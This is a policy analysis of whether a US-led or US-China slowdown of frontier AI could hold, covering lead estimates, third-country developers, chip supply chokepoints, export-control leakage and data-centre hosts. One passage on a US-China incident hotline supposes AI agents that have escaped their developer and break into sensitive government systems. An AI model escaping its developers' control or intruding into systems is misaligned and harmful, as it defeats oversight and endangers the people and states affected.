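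But the extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than almost any estimate of the present lead. His company, Anthropic, wants to widen the lead first. It argues that Chinese labs have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and by large-scale distillation, and that stopping both might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. In November 2026 the US government acted against one loophole by requiring licences to supply chips to foreign data centres that rent them to Chinese companies. It is too early to know how strictly the government will enforce the rule.

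The Trump administration favours flexibility for companies and voluntary safety pacts, according to Live Trading News. The White House has itself given a reason to doubt the usual objection to a US slowdown, that China would carry on at the same rate and take the lead. It said in a memorandum of April 2026 that models built by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking ability of GLM 5.1.

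A better argument for the administration's position is that a pause could weaken the advantages that produced the lead. Wang says that American labs' high revenue and large stock of chips attract talented engineers, including many from China. Ho finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Some of these researchers and engineers, and the investors who fund them, might leave a company that was not allowed to build better models. ChinaTalk expects American labs to suffer financially but doubts that all the lost revenue would go to Chinese rivals. China's shortage of chips would limit how many new customers those rivals could serve. Ho also expects AI systems to speed up AI research more in the next few years, which would favour the companies with the most chips to run them. An American limit on automated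 research would give up that advantage as it became more valuable.

These risks look small next to the lead if a limit delays progress by a few months. For a delay of a year or two, the United States would need either the wider lead that Anthropic hopes for or China's agreement to slow down as well.

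## Would the United States and China together be enough?

A slowdown that covered only the United States and China would stop nearly all of today's frontier training. It would probably last one to two years before a developer elsewhere reached the level at which the two had stopped. A rich government with many chips could get there sooner. As of December 2026, Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down.

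### The case for two

American and Chinese companies make nearly all of the strongest models. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compiles its Intelligence Index from a set of tests. On June 7, 2026, eight American and six Chinese models held the top 14 places on the index, according to the copy in MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026). More than 80% of the world's AI chips are also in the two countries.

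Scher and colleagues also think a coalition led by the United States and China could attract nearly all other states by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and could sanction those that held out. In their draft agreement, the two countries are the first members of an executive council, which can admit other powerful states later. They keep the council small because every extra member makes the rules harder to change. States that refused to join the agreement would lose the right to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence.

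The argument depends on both governments being very worried about superintelligence. If they were only mildly worried, they might not spend much money or goodwill on pressing other countries to join. It also supports an agreement that the two countries lead and almost all others join. Scher and colleagues expect that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would undermine a pact between the two, "likely in a couple of years".

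### Where the "couple of years" comes from

Scher and colleagues cite one source for the estimate, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, a web page that charts the scores of each country's best models, which they consulted in October 2025. They show no calculation from scores to years, so their figure is best treated as a judgement made from a chart. They also say it is unclear how long anyone would need to get from the current frontier to superintelligence. The "couple of years" is therefore the time a third country would need to catch up, and the danger they fear most might come later.

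Their six-month estimate for a pause by the United States alone gives some idea of the margin of error. Artificial Analysis' *中国人工智能现状* (2025), which covers the second quarter of 2025, put the American lead over China at less than three months, down from more than a year. Scher and colleagues may have allowed for unreleased models, or for the time a follower needs to train a new one, but their figure is still at least double that of the company whose data they cite. The gap between the United States and China has the most evidence behind it, so estimates of a third country's lag deserve a wider margin of error.

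The estimate is difficult to redo with current scores. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models when it released version 5 of its index. Globaia switched to Epoch's index for this reason.

### The next developers

The best-known developer outside the United States and China is Mistral, in France. Canada has Cohere, South Korea has LG's AI research arm, Japan has Sakana AI and Israel has AI21 Labs. In the United Arab Emirates, the state-backed Technology Innovation Institute makes the Falcon models. Britain's strongest laboratory, Google DeepMind, is owned by an American company.

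The June ranking sets an upper limit on how good these developers' models were:

| Model | Home of developer | Score, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | United States | 61.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | United States | 60.2 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | China | 56.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | China | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | United States | 53.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (13th place) | China | 51.5 |
| Best model from any other country | – | 51.5 at most |

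No third country had a model in the top 14 on the Artificial Analysis index, so the best model from any of these countries was at least ten points behind the leader. It also ranked behind GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, so the lag was at least four months and probably much longer. These scores cannot be compared with later ones because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index.

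The order of countries after the United States and China is less certain. Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape* summarises a 2026 conference talk on the same index, in which the speaker named France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as notable contributors after those two. The summary does not mention Britain, Canada, Japan or Israel, but it is short, so this is only weak evidence that they rank lower.

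AI expertise is more widely spread than strong models are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI research is becoming more geographically distributed, and that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per person. Neither country is usually listed among the next developers of frontier AI, but either could be if it bought enough chips.

### Could one of them catch up in two years?

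Computing power offers a way to check how far behind third countries are without relying on test scores. Based on the Institute for Progress's estimate for China, each doubling of computing power corresponds to a little over three months of lead. The baseline here is OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Developer's H100-equivalents | OpenAI's advantage | Implied lag |
|---|---|---|
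| 10,000 | 174-fold | 24 months |
| 30,000 | 58-fold | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 17-fold | 13 months |
| 300,000 | 6-fold | 8 months |

A lag of "a couple of years" therefore fits a company with around 10,000 chips. The top rows are the least reliable, because the institute derived its rule from a 16-fold gap and may not have meant it to apply to a 174-fold one. OpenAI also has more chips now. If its fleet grew as fast as the world's stock in 2026, every lag in the table would be four or five months longer.

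Copying would shorten the lags. A French or Emirati developer could distil from models already on sale, as Chinese labs do. It could also continue training a Chinese open-weight model instead of its own best model. It would still have to close the remaining gap with its own chips, which is the slow part. With 100,000 chips, and if copying gained it the same 6.5 months that the institute credits to Chinese labs, it might need about seven months.

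How long outsiders would take to catch up also depends on how fast the leaders were moving before a pact. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, with 1.3 or three times also plausible. If the leaders had moved at double speed for the last year before a pact, an outsider still moving at the old speed would need two years to make the same progress. But METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI systems that help researchers, and outsiders can rent many of the same systems, so they could speed up too. It is hard to tell which effect would be larger.

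The estimate by Scher and colleagues is therefore reasonable for the companies that exist now, but too long for a national project with a large budget. It also assumes that nobody in the third country is already using an American or Chinese company's unpublished methods.

### Foreign laboratories' branches

Mistral, in Paris, answers to French and European law, so only those governments can order it to stop. Google DeepMind, in London, answers to British law, but the United States could also act through its American parent company.

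No American rule limits AI training anywhere yet. The closest is the chip rule of November 16, 2026, which controls who receives advanced chips. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences to ship them to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies with headquarters in the United States. An American developer could therefore still send chips to its own site in one of these countries without a licence.

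The other candidate is the accord that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed with the White House in September. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that, after a meeting on December 3, the White House said the companies had promised minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and an external auditor by the end of December. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes the White House statement directly. The accord is voluntary and concerns oversight, so a company could keep all of these promises without training its next model more slowly.

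A future American limit could cover foreign branches if Congress wrote it that way. The US embargo on Cuba, for example, binds foreign companies that Americans own or control. Canada and the European Union responded in 1996 with laws forbidding their companies to comply. Britain might do the same to protect a laboratory it values, so its consent would make an American rule much easier to enforce.

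Even a rule that worked would bind the company but not its staff. Mistral's three founders had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. If Washington paused DeepMind, some of its researchers could leave and start a new British developer.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

US and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue under the Trump administration in September 2026, as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

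Xi Jinping visited the White House on September 24. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue their dialogue. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the next round was due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

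The channel would be useful if AI agents that had escaped their developer broke into sensitive Chinese or American systems, because neither government has a clear way to assure the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives this example in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who will staff each end of the line. But a hotline does not limit training runs, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

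Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries and that American labs needed to keep their lead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

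Trump's position is not entirely consistent. In Shenzhen he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That same week, Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may have meant national rules rather than international ones. Either way, he has refused to slow down, and around the September summit he posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is", according to a Brussels Times commentary on the summit. Some members of Congress disagree. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

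Xi speaks more favorably of safety, but he has not offered to slow down either. In Shenzhen he again asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering. According to the Brussels Times, Beijing would see it as an attempt to freeze an American lead, because a slowdown that also bound China would stop the race while American labs were still ahead. The American chip rule came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

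Each government also has some reason to think that its position will improve with time, which gives it little reason to accept a freeze. Bessent believes that China is probably many years behind in chips. The Brussels Times points out that China is narrowing the gap in models and adding electricity generation much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

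Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, tries to avoid this problem by suggesting that the two countries negotiate when to slow down instead of how fast to go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, and on which development steps to pause when the signs appeared. Neither side would have to give anything up at first. But this only postpones the question of trust, since Wagman argues that restraint is rational only when each side is confident that the other is also bound. She thinks it would be enough to make cheating easy to detect and damaging to the side that cheats.

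Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Their trade truce runs out on January 10, 2027, so trade talks may leave little time to discuss AI.

### The states outside the talks

A pact between the United States and China would leave other governments to live with rules they had no part in writing. The Brussels Times puts Europe in the "N-2 group", the countries other than the two leaders. Europe has a large economy but is far behind in computing power and frontier models, and it has no seat in the talks. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen endorsed pacing on September 16, and eight EU member states backed a call at the UN General Assembly for control of frontier models. Neither statement had any visible effect on the Trump–Xi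 summit a few days later.

The complaint matters for a slowdown because France has Mistral, one of the strongest developers outside the two powers. Europe may be fairly easy to bring in, since the Commission already supports the aim and the EU's AI Act provides for model evaluation, incident reporting and capability thresholds. But von der Leyen does not speak for the French government, which might resent a rule that froze Mistral at its present distance from the leaders. Beijing's objection to Amodei's plan would then apply more strongly, because Mistral is further behind than the Chinese companies.

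The Brussels Times predicts that the world will divide into an American-led club for allies and a Chinese-led club for the Global South, with the two powers managing their own incidents bilaterally. China has begun to build its club. It formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a Shanghai conference in July 2026, according to Asia Times. The World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that China promotes, was founded on July 29, according to The Brussels Times.

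If Beijing ever accepted a slowdown, the organisation could help it bring in states that Washington has less influence over. For now the organisation makes a slowdown harder, because it centres on open-source models, and a member that receives a strong open-weight model has a better starting point for its own development. China also has a commercial reason to continue. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, American models' share of traffic fell from about 70% to about 30% in a year, while cheap Chinese models gained share.

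## Which chip-making states would have to take part?

Besides the United States, four jurisdictions control steps in making AI chips that nobody else could quickly take over: Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. A slowdown of a few months would not need them, because non-participants would be training on chips they already had. For a slowdown to last beyond a year or two, companies in these four places would have to stop supplying non-participants, either because their own governments agreed or because American law left them little choice. The other chip-making states could not impose a slowdown on China by refusing to sell to it, because China makes its own AI chips, far fewer than Nvidia does but enough for very large training runs.

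New supply matters because the stock of chips is growing fast. States other than the United States and China together held about 3 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. If their stock grew at the recent world rate of 2.6 times a year, it would reach about 8 million after one year and 20 million after two. A slowdown might speed this up, because if American and Chinese developers bought fewer chips, manufacturers would have spare capacity and a good reason to find customers elsewhere.

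### From design to server

*How AI Chips Are Made*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, divides the work into design, fabrication and packaging. Other firms then build the chips into servers.

American companies dominate AI chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, measured by value. None of the four owns a factory that can make its processors, so they send their designs to outside factories, almost always TSMC's in Taiwan.

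The factory builds transistors in many layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, projects a pattern onto it, and then etches material away or adds more. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. ASML depends on two German suppliers, Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which prints coarser patterns. A factory can still print fairly fine patterns with them by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips. ASML leads in DUV machines too, though Nikon in Japan also makes them.

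The tools that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers come mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Japanese companies also make most of the world's photoresist.

An AI processor also needs very fast memory next to it, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Penchan, a personal website that compiles industry estimates, puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue at 54% to 57% and the other two at around 20% each, though it is not a strong source.

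TSMC then mounts the processor and the memory on a shared base, a process it calls CoWoS. Assemblers such as Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, put the finished chips into servers. They have plants in several countries and plenty of competitors, so a government could not stop much by controlling this last step.

| Step | Main firms | Home | Share of the world market | Who would have to refuse to sell |
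|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Over 90%, judged by packaging and memory used | Nobody could close this step, since China designs its own chips |
| EUV lithography | ASML, with Zeiss and Trumpf | Netherlands, Germany | All | The Netherlands |
| Etching, deposition, inspection | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan | Most | The United States and Japan together |
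| Fabrication at 3 to 5 nm | TSMC | Taiwan | The vast majority | Taiwan, and in time South Korea and the United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Nearly all | South Korea and the United States together |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Nearly all | Taiwan |

Unusually few companies make AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with the equipment that governments control to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. Each type of that equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

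An inspector could tell AI chips from other products more easily at some production steps than at others. The same four American designers used only about 12% of advanced logic production in 2025, since the same factories also make chips for phones and laptops. A limit on advanced wafers would therefore affect products unrelated to frontier AI, and an inspector would have to check what was on each wafer. Advanced packaging and HBM go almost entirely into AI chips, so they would be simpler to count, and only a handful of companies would be involved.

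### If one state stayed out

Making an AI chip requires every step of production, so a chip-making state that stayed out of a slowdown could help another non-participant only with the steps it performs. The effect of that help would depend on which steps the other country lacked.

Taiwan could do less damage by staying out of a slowdown than its market share suggests. TSMC could keep its existing machines running for a while, but it would soon need spare parts and engineers from ASML, American design software, and memory from South Korea or Micron. The memory would probably run out first, within months. But if Taiwan alone stopped supplying non-participants, they would lose almost all their supply of new AI chips. Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but designers would have to rework their chips for them, which would probably take a year or two, and both have far less capacity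 than TSMC. Even TSMC needs time to expand. By Penchan's figures, it planned to raise its packaging output from 70,000 or 80,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 120,000 or 130,000 a year later.

If the Netherlands stayed out, the harm would be greater but slower to arrive. A Chinese chipmaker that bought EUV machines from ASML would need months to install them and probably several years to master them, since TSMC spent years on EUV before using it in volume. Dutch participation therefore matters little to a one-year slowdown but a great deal to a ten-year one. No other supplier is close to matching ASML, and Epoch AI expects that China's own advanced lithography machines will probably not arrive until after 2030. EUV is therefore the clearest chokepoint in the chain, a step that one government could close by itself.

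China could exploit South Korea's absence faster than any other state's, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) currently limits Chinese AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, its output that year would rise from just under 1 million H100-equivalents to about 11 million. Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible, as the memory would cost over $40 billion. Open sales by South Korean companies could make such an increase possible, if Huawei could get enough processors to go with the memory. A country without its own chip factories would gain nothing from Korean memory alone.

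Japan matters mostly because it can supply tools that the United States stops selling. Tokyo Electron competes with the American toolmakers, so an American ban on a type of tool works only if Japan bans it too. Japan also has leverage of its own in photoresist. During a political dispute in 2019, it tightened export licensing for three chipmaking chemicals bound for South Korea, including photoresist, and Korean manufacturers rushed to find other suppliers.

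### What happened after October 2022

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips. It acted without its allies, so the next two years are a fair test of what happens when some chip-making states join a restriction late.

The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to add their own controls, which took effect in Japan that July and in the Netherlands in September. Even so, Chinese firms bought $38 billion of tools from the five largest makers (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. These figures come from a US House committee investigation reported by the market research firm TrendForce (2025). China accounted for 44% of Tokyo Electron's sales in 2024, up from roughly a quarter in 2022, and for 36% of ASML's. By ASML's own accounts, its sales to China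 rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to €7 billion in 2023 and €10 billion in 2024.

In *New Investigation Reveals U.S. and Allied Companies Boosted the CCP's Semiconductor Industry* (2025), the House Select Committee on the CCP blamed U.S. allies as well as American firms. Its main complaint was that American companies could not sell chipmaking tools to certain Chinese chipmakers but Dutch and Japanese companies could, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese firms as Washington tightened the limits on American companies. The committee wanted the allies to ban sales of these tools to all of China, since a ban on named companies is easier to get around.

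The rise in sales makes the failure look worse than it was, though. The five companies broke no law, and much of what they sold was older equipment for ordinary chips. Chinese buyers also had a strong reason to stock up before the rules got tighter. American firms sold heavily to China too, which provided 42% of Lam's sales and 41% of KLA's, so the allies' gains did not come only from business that Americans had given up.

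The restriction has held for EUV machines, which only ASML makes. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping them to China since 2019, and ASML has never delivered one there. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has had to rely on DUV machines and repeated exposures. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the TSMC process for Nvidia's next chips. It expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until at least the end of the decade.

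Controls on new chip-making tools took years to show an effect because factories could keep using the tools they already had. A ban on memory or finished processors works sooner. Tool controls alone would come too late for a slowdown that has to take effect within a year.

Leakage has since moved to newer kinds of tools. Huawei plans to get around its poor lithography by stacking processors vertically, which requires machines that bond pieces of silicon together precisely. Epoch found that most of these machines fall outside the export controls. Its list of suppliers includes EV Group in Austria, which makes the machines for bonding whole wafers, and Besi in the Netherlands. Besi made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year. Export controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching the tiny vertical holes that connect the layers,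 but not Tokyo Electron's. If stacking succeeds, Austria will be among the states whose participation matters.

### How American law applies to foreign factories

The US government can restrict a sale between two foreign companies if American technology went into the product, mainly through the foreign direct product rule. A chip made abroad needs an American licence if its maker used certain American software or technology, or a factory whose main equipment derives from them, and if the chip is going to a buyer or country the rule covers. Every advanced chip factory uses American tools and design software, so the rule can apply to nearly every advanced chip. Under a separate test, a foreign product usually needs a licence if American content makes up more than a quarter of its value, and for some products the limit is lower.

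A foreign company that ignores these rules risks large fines and the loss of its American supplies, which TSMC could not survive for long. The United States can therefore bind a foreign company without its government's consent, and AI Futures Project describes TSMC as within the American sphere of influence for this reason. In 2020 the United States changed the rule to cover Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. The October 2022 controls also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

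The rule has failed in several ways. Huawei got around its ban in 2024 by buying about $500 million of TSMC's 7 nm wafers through a shell company called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. A later examination of Huawei's leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. This could have happened without TSMC intending it, because a chipmaker knows the customer's name and the design but has to guess who will use the chip.

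Delay weakened the chip controls more than deception did. In December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM that took effect the next month. By then Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks of foreign memory, mostly in the last few months of the year, and Epoch estimates that the stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million of Huawei's chips. Epoch also suspects that two Samsung distributors have smuggled more since, but this is speculative because it is inferred from jumps in the distributors' published revenue. A slowdown announced well before it started would invite the same rush.

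Washington has also chosen not to use its full powers. When it extended the foreign direct product rule to chip tools made abroad, in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had controls of their own. It would have had a strong claim to jurisdiction over ASML, because the company makes its light sources in California. In December 2025 President Trump announced plans to let Nvidia sell its H200 to China, which would be the most powerful AI chip the United States has approved for sale there, according to McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. A slowdown that depended on American law alone would last only as long as the American government wanted it to.

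The law also covers less than a slowdown would need. It can stop Samsung from supplying a developer in a non-participating state, but it does not limit the size of models that South Korean developers train on chips already in the country. South Korea would have to agree to such a limit.

When a company has its headquarters in one country and produces in another, both governments can have leverage over the same product. The Cambridge study by Liu and Turobov divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements, such as chip design or helium, and records headquarters and production separately for 47 countries and territories. Vietnam hosts four positions, including the assembly and testing of chips for foreign companies. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as Taiwan, so a Taiwanese order to stop would also have to be carried out at a factory in the United States. Samsung and SK Hynix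 both have large memory factories in China, which gives Beijing some leverage over them.

The study's counts do not measure how much power a position gives. Several companies supplying the same element count as one position, as does a company with no rival, so ASML's monopoly counts the same as a share in a crowded market. Liu and Turobov also examined 117 government policy documents. The documents never mention a third of the 137 elements, and the omissions are often in materials and packaging. A government may therefore have leverage over AI chips that its own strategy overlooks, and a treaty that invited only the best-known chip-making states could leave that government out.

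### China makes its own

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Because each is much weaker than Nvidia's, they amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. Even at the end of Epoch's range most favourable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

For a slowdown, the relevant measure is how large a training run China could complete, not how its chip output compares with Nvidia's. At 50% utilisation, 880,000 H100-equivalents could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 26 days. Much of that output depends on the stockpiled foreign memory, which Epoch expects to run out in 2026. But the 240,000 chips for which Huawei has Chinese-made HBM, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s, could still finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks and one of 10^27 in about six months. So even a complete blockade of chips and memory would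 leave China able to cross any training threshold near today's levels.

These times are optimistic because they assume that the chips sit in one place and work together well. Huawei's software is far less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. At a quarter of the assumed efficiency, the run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 11 weeks, which would still not be much of an obstacle to a determined state.

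Huawei's future growth is more disputed than its current output. Epoch thinks that with only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, from 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025 to a forecast 100,000 in 2028. Epoch says Chinese HBM is two generations behind the best. Futurum, a consultancy, puts the gap at one generation in *Escape Velocity*, since CXMT is shipping in 2026 the type of memory that SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024. Epoch's estimate is more careful about the number of working stacks, which is a separate question from the quality of a sample. CXMT has also faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC, though it still cannot buy EUV machines, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*.

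Whoever is right, the limit on China's chip production looks loose by 2030. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia should make in 2028, and McGuire also thinks that Huawei can't catch up. But it is more than the 10 to 11 million that the United States had within its borders in January 2026. Export controls can therefore keep China behind while the race continues, but they won't keep its computing power below a fixed limit for long.

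Chinese toolmakers are furthest along in the steps that don't need lithography. Naura unveiled a bonding machine in March 2026, and Hwatsing has become the leading domestic maker of polishing equipment. China's chip packagers have decades of experience assembling chips for foreign companies, but they haven't yet shown that they can reliably bond two large AI processors. Epoch puts the first such Ascend chip in 2030. China's ambitions in chips long predate the export controls. Its 2014 plan set up a state fund with $26.1 billion and aimed to lead every part of the industry by 2030, according to Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries*. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, now says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China more than 70% self-sufficient across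 the whole chip industry by 2028. The 70% would probably leave out the machines that are hardest to make, and an industry lobbying for state support has reason to sound confident.

China can also retaliate against chip-making states that cut it off. More than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy come from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that the industry needs, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). In June 2026 China tightened exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, according to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026). But a full rupture would hurt China more. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a chip supply disruption as the United States.

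The problem gets much smaller if China joins the agreement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the institute that drafted the proposal for a worldwide halt, thinks a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would leave outsiders with almost no chance of making the most advanced AI chips. This seems right for the next several years, because no state outside the coalition has both advanced chip factories and a domestic toolmaking industry. But it has little bearing on weaker chips, and an outsider could do a good deal with chips it bought before the agreement.

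### Pax Silica

The chip-making states already have a forum, Pax Silica, though they set it up for a different purpose. It is an American-led declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to data centres. Seven countries signed it in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026, while The Philippine Star's *Pax Silica* (2026) counted 24 countries in October. The difference may be the European Union, which signed in its own right in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

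The Netherlands took part in Pax Silica from the start but did not sign until June 24, 2026. The Dutch government's *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026) quotes its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, as saying the alliance would strengthen the country's trading position. Signing did not settle the argument over what ASML may sell to China. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance* describes continuing tension over ASML and the restrictions in the MATCH Act, an American bill. Germany, the home of Zeiss and Trumpf, also joined in June. Taiwan has not signed but endorsed the principles in a separate joint statement, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*.

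The Pax Silica declaration does not oblige its signatories to refuse chip sales. Singapore's digital ministry called it non-binding when Singapore signed (MDDI, 2025), and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* finds no new chip policies in it.

A smaller group went a little further on November 15, 2026, with the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints. The signatories promised to set up working groups, including one on AI security, and reaffirmed that they would cooperate in enforcing their separate rules on sensitive technology. Ten countries signed, including Japan and South Korea. The group lacks the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose governments could most easily stop the supply of new AI chips. The signatories also committed to growth led by "super intelligence", which is close to the opposite of a slowdown.

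Pax Silica offers a coalition led by chip-making states a list of members and some habits of cooperation. It would be less useful for a slowdown that included China, because Washington designed it partly to reduce dependence on China.

Taiwan would be the hardest member to bring in formally, because China claims the island and would object to any treaty that Taiwan signed as a state. Taiwan also has reason to be wary of stopping sales to China. Many people think its hold on chip production discourages a Chinese attack, and Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, notes that this protection could weaken as export controls cut China off from Taiwan's best chips. A slowdown that Beijing had accepted would ease this worry. In practice, Taiwan would probably take part through its own export rules and TSMC's compliance with American law, without signing any agreement that Beijing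 had signed.

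## Do the Gulf states and other data-centre hosts have to take part?

Cutting off new chips doesn't affect those already running in data centres abroad, so a slowdown also has to deal with the states that host them. It could probably hold for about a year without most of those states if the countries whose companies supply and rent the chips enforced it. The host states most likely to be needed are Malaysia, which already has enough chips for a training run of 10^27 FLOP, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which is about to have enough.

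A host could undermine a slowdown even if it had no AI developer of its own. A company stopped by its own government could rent chips there. Local traders could resell chips to buyers who cannot import them legally. A host could also join the slowdown, leave a year later and keep every chip on its soil, including those owned by foreign companies. The owners could withhold spare parts and software updates, but most of the chips would go on working for years.

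### What is running in the Gulf and what is only planned

In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus near Abu Dhabi, with a first phase of one gigawatt. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building that phase, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. According to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026), the first 200 megawatts should come online in 2026, and everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned. In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* reported that the 200 megawatts were almost finished.

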